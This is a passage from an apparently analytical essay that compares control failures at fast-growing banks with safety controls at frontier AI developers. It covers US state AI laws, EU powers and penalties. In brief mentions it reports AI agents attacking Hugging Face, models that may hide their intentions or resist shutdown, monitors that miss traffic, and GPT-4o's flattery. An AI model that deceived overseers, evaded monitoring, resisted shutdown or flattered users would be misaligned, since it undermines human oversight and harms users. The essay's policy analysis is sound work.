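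Control failures can cost a firm the most when it still needs a licence. Revolut, another British payments firm, applied for a UK banking licence in 2021 and received one, with restrictions, only in July 2024. Its crime controls were one issue, and another was that weaknesses in its computer systems had kept its auditor from verifying much of its 2021 revenue. American Banker reported that the Bank of Lithuania fined Revolut about $3.8m for money laundering failures in the same week as New York's action against Block. The three-year wait for a British licence probably cost Revolut far more than that fine.

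### What the American state laws require of AI developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier AI. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500m, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Law | In force | Main duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
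|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | 15 days | $1m per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Register with the state and publish a safety framework | 72 hours | $1m, then $3m for repeat violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Publish safety practices and pay for independent audits | 72 hours | $1m for a first violation |

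SB 53 gives legal force to the promises discussed in the last section. A large developer can face a penalty for breaking its published framework, even though it wrote the framework and can revise it. The law may therefore encourage developers to make less specific promises, which are harder to break.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains that because companies hold most of the expertise, the law lets them design their own safeguards but makes them disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The report concedes that California still needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate AI systems and ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey supports the same approach, arguing that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology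 that changes faster than detailed rules can.

The bank cases suggest that checking will be the hard part. Outsiders learned how far Monzo and Starling had fallen behind because an examiner or a skilled person read the files. SB 53 does not set up routine examinations of that kind.

SB 53 did not cover its first large test, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law, a developer must report losing control of a model only if the loss of control causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

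The deadlines also have a weakness, because they give more time to developers with poor monitoring. In Illinois the 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Starling waited 34 days to tell the FCA about the fault that let expelled customers back in, so it would have missed both that deadline and California's longer one. But OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, and this kind of deadline would not have started to run until then.

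### New York's financial regulator and AI

The New York office that will oversee the RAISE Act is part of the Department of Financial Services, which fined Block. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust opened registration in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers must register by 1 January 2027. The department can write further rules, including new reporting requirements, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

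The department has long experience with firms that outgrow their controls, but it has much less power over AI developers than it had over Block. Block needed a licence to move money in New York, which allowed the department to examine its records. The department could also have revoked the licence. An AI developer only has to register, and the state attorney general, who set up a unit for the purpose in November, will enforce the law.

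New York's new AI oversight office is also small. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that it made its first full-time hire in September. It should not have to depend entirely on the state budget, since KPMG notes a charge on large developers that covers part of the cost of administering such a law.

New York could also borrow a method from the Block case, in which 48 states acted together. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential AI safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. Regulators would then be less likely to miss a developer's fault, because several offices would see each report.

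### Who can safely report a problem

Monzo's internal reports show that staff often know about a weakness years before a regulator acts, so protecting whistleblowers makes detection more likely. California and Illinois protect whistleblowers in their AI laws, but the RAISE Act does not, according to DLA Piper (2026).

California's AI whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had reduced the number of people covered. An equivalent bank law would have covered Monzo's compliance staff. The California law probably would not cover Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, although the state's general employment law protects any worker who reports law-breaking.

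SB 53 also requires large developers to give those employees an anonymous reporting channel and to share their reports with directors every quarter. Such a rule might have helped at Starling, where auditors' findings did not properly reach the board.

### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules with fines since August 2026. Developers of models already on sale when the rules began have until August 2027 to comply. The strictest duties apply by default to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* compares this threshold with the American one, which is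 ten times as high.

The Commission has far better access than the American states. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and ask for access to the source code. It can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15m, whichever is higher.

These powers were four months old at the start of December 2026. The FCA fined Starling three years after restricting it, so an absence of large EU fines in the first year or two would be weak evidence that developers were complying.

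### Maximum penalties against AI revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $16.8bn in the third quarter of 2026, or about $183m a day. At that rate, it earns California's maximum penalty of $1m in about eight minutes, and New York's of $3m for a repeat violation in about 24. Monzo's 2025 fine equalled six days of the bank's revenue, which for Anthropic would be about $1.1bn. The state penalties apply to each violation, but it would take about 1,100 violations at $1m each to reach that figure.

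The EU's limit on fines is much closer to what the banks paid. If Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue only matched its third-quarter revenue, its 2026 total would be about $50bn and the 3% limit about $1.5bn. But the limit is based on the previous financial year's revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, so the limit on a fine in 2026 would have been far lower than the company's current size suggests. The FCA's calculation also lags behind a fast-growing firm's growth.

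In the formula, F under the state laws is so small that even certain detection would barely affect a large developer's calculation. The laws have to influence large developers in other ways, such as through the embarrassment of a published violation, lawsuits that use the disclosures as evidence, or the loss of customers. These consequences can be serious. Character.AI, which is not a frontier developer and so falls outside all three laws, cited possible liabilities from lawsuits as one reason for its bankruptcy.

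### Federal attempts to override the states

The states' 2026 settlement obliges Block to pay its customers the promised compensation even if the federal government drops its own order. This matters because the federal administration that took office in January 2025 cancelled several of the CFPB's earlier settlements, including one that required Navy Federal Credit Union to refund $80m to its customers, according to the California Attorney General.

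AI developers could stop facing that second layer of enforcement, which comes from the states. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Illinois passed its own AI law seven months later. It was the first to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. If Congress overrode the states, the main change for developers would be the end of their duties to disclose and report, since the fines are small.

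None of the three state laws lets an official stop a release, but the federal government has shown that it can act quickly. The federal order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 came three days after the model's launch. Anthropic paid no fine but lost up to 19 days of sales, and it had no chance to grow before taking that loss.

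## How far the lessons carry over to AI developers

The bank cases apply to AI developers only if fast growth tends to weaken a firm's controls and AI developers are enough like banks for growth to affect them in the same way. The cases alone don't establish either condition, and they include only firms that failed.

### Does growth weaken controls?

The FCA's 2021 review of six challenger banks is the nearest thing to a fair sample of financial crime controls. The FCA chose the six because they were new and customers could join quickly. According to its *Financial crime controls at challenger banks* (2022), they made up more than half of the relevant firms, so the sector had at most 11. Most of the six, so at least four, did not ask customers about income and occupation. Even if every bank outside the review did, more than a third of the sector had this gap.

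The reviewers also found that some banks regularly updated their financial crime policies and fitted them to their own risks. Some checked new customers against CIFAS, the fraud database that Monzo took nearly two years to start using after its own test. Many challenger banks depend on rapid growth to survive, so they had similar reasons to keep sign-up short, and some still had better controls than others. But the FCA did not publish each bank's growth rate or say which bank did what, so readers can't check whether the slower-growing banks had better controls.

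The clearest sign that growth mattered comes from banks that were already improving their controls. At some, the work was so slow and had so little oversight that the controls could not keep up with changes in the business. A bank with a fixed set of products could have run the same slow programme and eventually caught up.

The review did not include older banks for comparison. The FCA thought challengers and older banks faced much the same crime risks, and it told the challengers that the themes in an earlier letter about common failings at retail banks applied to them too. Some of the weaknesses were therefore not unique to young firms.

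Accounting research offers larger samples. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made executives of listed companies report whether their controls worked and disclose any "material weakness", a flaw that leaves more than a remote chance of a significant error in the published accounts. *Determinants of weaknesses in internal control over financial reporting* (Doyle, Ge and McVay, 2007) studied 779 companies that disclosed one between August 2002 and 2005. These companies tended to be smaller, younger, financially weaker, more complex, growing rapidly or restructuring.

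Fast growth often coincides with other factors linked to control weaknesses, since a firm that doubles in a year is usually young and has often just reorganised. Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and Kinney (2007), in *The discovery and reporting of internal control deficiencies prior to SOX-mandated audits*, found that companies reporting problems had more complex operations and more recent organisational change. These correlations cannot show that slower growth would have prevented the weaknesses.

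Doyle and colleagues also separated companies whose controls were weak throughout from those with a fault in one area of the accounts. The first group were smaller, younger and financially weaker, while the second were financially healthy but had complex, diversified and rapidly changing operations. Anthropic is young but neither small nor short of money, so if the pattern carries over, Anthropic should have isolated faults in particular controls more often than weak controls throughout. Character.AI, a small company that ran out of cash, looks more like the first group.

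The researchers could count only weaknesses that companies found and disclosed. Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues found that companies reporting weaknesses were more likely to use a dominant audit firm and had more often faced enforcement action or corrected their accounts. Some companies with clean reports may not have looked as hard. These differences in detection could exaggerate or understate the link between growth and weaknesses, because investors may scrutinize a fast-growing company more closely while its overworked accountants notice less.

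Companies also have a stronger self-interest in keeping accurate accounts than in preventing harm to strangers, so growth may weaken safety controls more than these studies suggest.

### The industry with the fewest weaknesses

*The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (Ge and McVay, 2005) suggests why controls fall behind. It examined 493 weaknesses described by 261 companies. Most stemmed from too few resources for accounting, often a shortage of qualified staff. That matches what regulators found at Block and Coinbase, where the work grew faster than the number of people able to do it.

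Among the companies in a large financial database, about 6% of computer companies (51 of 853) disclosed such a weakness, compared with 1.6% of banks and insurers (22 of 1,377). Many of the computer companies sold software or internet services.

Ge and McVay attribute the banks' better record to regulation. A 1991 federal law required American banks to report each year on whether their controls worked and to have outside accountants examine the report. Ge and McVay's figure mixes banks with insurers, and supervisors also watch banks closely in other ways, so the law may deserve only part of the credit. Still, an industry with a decade of compulsory, independently checked reporting disclosed weaknesses at about a quarter of the computer industry's rate.

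Good accounting controls have not guaranteed good crime controls, however, as several large and long-established American financial firms have shown.

### Old firms that fell behind

| Firm | What went wrong | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Express | It did not properly report about $13bn of suspicious activity | About a decade | $350m, October 2026 |
| UBS Financial Services | It did not properly monitor 61,500 foreign currency transfers worth $10.5bn | January 2019 to mid-2023 | $125m, July 2026 |
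| TD Bank | It did not update its defences for risks it knew about | January 2014 to October 2023 | $1.8bn, October 2024 |

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to break the Bank Secrecy Act, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* describes a "flat cost paradigm" that senior executives enforced. A post on NYU's compliance blog explains that this rule did not allow the bank's budget to rise year to year, even as profits and risk grew.

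A frozen budget can leave a bank's controls as far behind as rapid growth does, but it takes longer. If the activity a bank must check grows by 5% a year, each dollar has to cover about 1.6 times as much after ten years of flat spending. A firm growing 2.7-fold a year, as Monzo did, would reach the same point about six months after freezing its budget, and one growing at Anthropic's third-quarter rate would reach it in about four months. Growth shortens the time a firm can neglect its controls without much harm, but managers at firms of any age can neglect them.

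American Express concentrated on the risks in its fairly small deposit business and gave too little attention to its much larger card business, according to BNN Bloomberg's *American Express fined US$350M for insufficient anti-money laundering program* (2026). Regulators also found inexperienced staff, weak training and weak independent testing, according to *OCC Fines American Express National Bank $350 Million Over Anti-Money Laundering Failures* (2026). American Express neither admitted nor denied the findings.

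An AI developer could make a similar mistake by testing thoroughly for the dangers in its safety framework while most of its customers moved to a use that the framework barely covers. OpenAI came close to this in April 2025, when it had a framework for catastrophic dangers but no release test for the flattery that made its GPT-4o update harmful.

UBS had plenty of money and an explicit warning. In December 2018 its American brokerage paid $14.5m to settle earlier failures in monitoring foreign currency transfers. It told the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that enforces money laundering laws, that it expected a new system by mid-2019. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), the system arrived in March 2021 and missed many transfers until 2023 because of poor planning and testing.

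Until the new system arrived, UBS monitored transfers through its commodities accounts with a report that staff compiled by hand. They took a dozen steps to query four systems and paste the results into a spreadsheet. In one run, nearly half the records lacked a valid account number. A formula also undercounted customers' transfers for about two years, and the employees who found the error did not immediately tell anyone more senior.

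The report was supposed to run quarterly, but two runs covered nearly all of 2019. The president of UBS's American holding company insisted on monthly checks or an end to such transfers. UBS did neither before it retired the report. A senior executive saw the problem and gave a clear instruction, which Monzo's compliance staff could not do, but the lag continued.

The fine equalled about 22 hours of the UBS group's 2025 revenue. American Express's chief executive said the company did not expect its larger penalty, together with the cost of meeting regulators' demands, to change its financial forecasts for 2026 and 2027. A large, old firm can afford better controls than a start-up, but it can also more easily absorb the cost of not having them.

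These three firms are a selected sample too, drawn from an industry with thousands of members. They show that a firm doesn't necessarily outgrow the problem, but not that old firms have it as often as young ones. Ge and McVay's larger sample suggests that old firms have it less often, since smaller companies disclosed more weaknesses. Overall, the evidence makes it reasonable to ask a fast-growing AI developer to show that it has expanded its controls, but not to assume that it hasn't.

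### Unsettled methods

UBS could have copied the checks it adopted in 2021, such as looking for round sums and payments to high-risk countries, because comparable institutions had long used them. Banks know which crimes they are looking for, and governments give them official lists of sanctioned people. Banks usually fall behind by failing to do something that other banks already do.

Some of the work at AI developers resembles the banks' control work, including checking who opens an account, reviewing flagged conversations and making sure that an edited instruction doesn't break a chatbot. The lessons from banks apply to this work almost unchanged. For other dangers, there is no method to copy yet. Evaluators are still working out how to test a model that can work for 27 hours, and no one has a proven way to tell whether a model has learned to hide its intentions. More reviewers and a larger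 budget would help with these dangers only after researchers had developed methods for dealing with them.

This difference makes the outlook for AI developers worse than the bank cases suggest, because developers can fall behind through ignorance as well as neglect. It also makes their failures harder to judge. Monzo's compliance staff could write "regulatory breach" because they had a regulation to check the bank against. A worried employee at an AI developer often has to argue about what the standard should be before arguing that the company missed it.

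Companies can use unsettled science as an excuse to neglect precautions that are already well understood. Starling did not need research to tell its engineers about the restriction, and xAI did not need any to test Grok on a few extremist posts before updating it. Critics should therefore ask whether a competent company could have prevented each failure with the methods available at the time.

### Who can look inside

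After reviewing the six challenger banks, the FCA made some of them pay for an outside expert, known as a "skilled person", according to Linklaters' *FCA finds inadequacies in challenger banks financial crime controls*. FinCEN ordered UBS to have a third party search for suspicious payments the bank had missed, and to have its controls independently reviewed. American states have no comparable routine powers over AI developers, but the European Commission has had some since August 2026.

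Without such access, outsiders can take longer to discover an AI developer's lag, and a clean public record is weak evidence that there is none. Access alone is not enough either. FinCEN, two federal markets regulators and the brokerage industry's own supervisor all had authority to examine UBS, but UBS did not tell FinCEN that the promised repair had gone wrong. FinCEN discovered this only through an investigation that followed a regulatory examination.

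AI developers face a kind of scrutiny that banks don't, because anyone can probe a chatbot and publish the result, as Grok's users did. But public probing reveals little about how developers monitor their internal agents. METR and Redwood Research found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring only because the company gave them access.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Monzo could still close risky accounts years after opening them. By then, most of the stolen money that had passed through them could not be recovered, but closing them stopped further harm, and the total harm stayed small enough for the bank and the country to absorb. Regulators could therefore tolerate a repair that took more than four years.

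Some AI faults are easier to reverse than that, because a company that runs its model on its own computers can change it for everyone at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

Other harms cannot be undone. Besides the publication or theft of a model's weights, they include an epidemic started with a model's help and the loss of control over an AI system that can resist being shut down. For these harms, the risk adds up for as long as a repair takes. Suppose a gap in a safeguard carries a 1% chance each year of such a disaster. If the company takes 51 months to close the gap, as Monzo did with its controls, the chance of a disaster in the meantime is about 4%, and a thorough clean-up afterwards does not reduce it.

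The banks grew first and repaired their controls later, which was unlawful and costly, but they survived. An AI developer cannot take that approach to catastrophic risks, and a regulator cannot wait for harm to appear before intervening. Developers therefore need controls earlier than the comparison with banks suggests. The comparison may also mislead about how to improve those controls, because banks and their supervisors learned from thousands of past crimes, while a developer should not wait for even one catastrophe.

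### How fast the risk changes

A bank usually knows when its risk is about to change, because it chooses when to start offering loans or business accounts. Monzo's compliance staff could warn in 2018 that customer information would matter more as the bank added products. An AI developer may discover that a model has an important new ability only after training it, and sometimes only after customers have begun to use it.

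The pace of AI progress also makes ordinary review schedules inadequate. UBS's quarterly report was too infrequent even for foreign currency transfers, which change slowly compared with AI. At METR's latest rate, the length of task a model can complete grows about 1.8-fold in a quarter, so a developer that checked its safeguards every three months would face a noticeably more capable model each time.

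This difference gives more reason to expect a lag at AI developers, though they can partly offset it by using the new models to review logs, which no bank could do in 2018.

### Companies founded on safety

Monzo's founders wanted to build a better bank, and preventing money laundering was a duty that came with the licence. Anthropic, by contrast, was founded with safety as a stated aim, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit meant to make AI benefit humanity. Both employ many people who study how AI could go wrong.

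Those researchers give the companies an advantage. Before it released Fable 5, Anthropic could add researchers and engineers from its other teams to its safeguards work, while Coinbase had to rely on hastily trained contractors. Safety researchers also invent controls, which hardly any bank compliance department does. Anthropic published a list of its own lapses and paused new releases, which suggests that the founding aim still affects some decisions.

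But research and routine control are different jobs. A researcher may design an excellent monitor but not check every month that it covers every training run, and many talented people would find that work dull. A technical error at Anthropic exposed its models' reasoning to the code that scored them in training, even though the company employed some of the field's best-known safety researchers. Researchers who build safeguards are also poorly placed to judge them independently, which is why a bank's first line of defence does not audit itself.

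A safety mission can even weaken the case for restraint inside a company. Managers at an ordinary bank who ignore a warning know they are choosing growth, but managers who believe their company is safer than its rivals can sincerely see growth as part of the safety plan, which makes a warning easier to set aside. The mission therefore gives a developer better tools and more people who care about safety, but it does not make it more likely that someone independent will test whether the tools work.

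### What other industries offer

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Navigating AI Compliance, Part 1* draws on 11 cases of similar failures in fields as different as nuclear power and financial services, and sorts the failures into three types. The bank and AI cases fit these types fairly well.

| Type of failure | What goes wrong | At a bank | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Leaders don't commit to compliance, set the necessary policies or give staff the power to succeed | Monzo's managers left repeated warnings about sign-up unanswered | OpenAI had no release test for flattery and overrode its testers' unease |
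| Procedural | The firm has a policy, but its procedures or training don't match it | Starling didn't tell its engineers about the restriction | Some of Anthropic's tests could not establish the safety margin its policy required |
| Performance | An employee doesn't follow the process, or a system malfunctions | Starling's block on expelled customers stopped updating | An xAI employee changed Grok's instructions without the required review |

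How long a failure lasts can help classify it. A setting that breaks for an afternoon may be only a performance failure. Starling's sanctions setting was wrong for five and a half years, which was possible only because no procedure required anyone to test it and no manager asked for such a procedure. Fixing only the setting would leave the bank just as likely to miss the next fault.

The institute defines compliance failure in AI broadly, including breaches of a company's voluntary commitments and internal policies as well as the law. That suits an industry with few laws, but it means a company can reduce its possible breaches by making fewer commitments. Because the institute chose its 11 cases as failures, they help describe how controls break but, like the fintech fines, can't show how often.

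The institute names features of AI that make compliance harder, among them vague definitions of safety, models whose workings are difficult to interpret, and agents that blur who is liable for an action. A guest commentary, AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), takes a more optimistic view. It argues that each unusual trait of AI risk has a parallel somewhere:

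- AI risk changes quickly, as in financial markets, where a trading firm can lose millions in seconds.
- Some of it comes from an adversary, as in cybersecurity.
- It is broad, like the mix of legal, supply and staffing risks that any large company manages.
- Much of the harm falls on society, as with pollution.

The commentary borrows from finance the idea of giving each type of risk one named owner and having the owners meet regularly as a committee. That would have helped with Starling's restriction, which no manager clearly owned. It also borrows the use of both internal and external auditors from corporate risk management. It warns against learning from industries that change slowly, such as nuclear power. This is compatible with David Robinson's call for the rigour of a nuclear plant if developers check everything as a plant does but don't copy its schedule.

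Defences against money laundering may be a closer match than any of the four fields. They deal with opponents who adapt, payments that move in seconds and harm that falls mostly on outsiders. But they are narrower, since a bank's crime team doesn't also have to worry about biological weapons or the bank's software pursuing its own goals. Lessons from all these industries are most useful for a developer's dealings with its customers, and become less useful the further a danger is from customer misuse.

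### Compliance is not safety

The most serious objection to borrowing these lessons is that a firm can follow every rule and still be dangerous. In the FCA's review, all six challenger banks met the basic legal requirements for identifying customers, yet most had an incomplete picture of the risk those customers posed. The banks were also filing many more reports of suspicious activity than before, but these were often for very small sums that police were unlikely to pursue, and some listed payments without explaining what was suspicious about them. Anyone judging the banks by the number of reports would have thought they were improving.

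UBS offers a worse example, because it completed and documented a review that was nearly worthless. After it found the formula that undercounted transfers, it went back over the transactions it had missed and reported none of them to the authorities. One customer's owner was under investigation for money laundering, but the UBS investigator did no meaningful analysis of the transactions in light of that news.

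The objection is stronger for AI. If nobody knows how to make a highly capable model reliably do what people intend, then a developer with perfect records, independent auditors and a fully staffed risk team could still build a model that escapes its control. Its board might even be reassured by the paperwork and continue when it should have stopped. Evan Hubinger has admitted that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Such a plan requires a discovery that auditors cannot make, and compliance work takes up the time of engineers and managers who might otherwise be looking for it.

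Most of the failures at the banks involved safeguards that the firm or its regulator already considered necessary, but that covered too few cases or did not work. Few came from following a rule too literally. AI developers' arguments that their models are safe also depend on safeguards, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests and monitors that watch agents. If a monitor misses a quarter of the traffic, the argument fails for that quarter, however good the research behind it. Working controls are therefore necessary for safety, though they are not enough.

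Regulators have also learned not to rely on written policies alone. FinCEN warned firms against "papering" over apparent risks and told UBS's independent reviewer to judge how well the bank's defences worked against particular dangers, including drug cartels. It will waive up to $15m of the penalty if UBS completes the review satisfactorily and carries out its recommendations. Wirtz (2026), in *$125M UBS Fine Signals US Regulatory Shift*, sees the case as part of a move towards judging compliance by results. AI regulators could take the same approach by requiring developers to show that their controls catch misuse planted as a test, instead of asking whether they have a policy on misuse.

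Compliance is also evidence about things that are harder to observe. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer would stop training a dangerous model, but they can find out whether it finished its tests on time, covered all its training runs and told its engineers about its own limits. A company that fails at these easier tasks gives people good reason to doubt that it would keep a promise to stop training. Success is weaker evidence that it would, because stopping would require a much greater sacrifice.

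How much the reply matters depends on where the risk comes from. If most of the risk over the next few years comes from misuse, stolen models and safeguards that fail unnoticed, better controls could remove a large part of it. If nine-tenths comes from problems that nobody yet knows how to solve, even flawless controls would remove at most a tenth, and a risk function would be most useful if it delayed a release until researchers had solved those problems.
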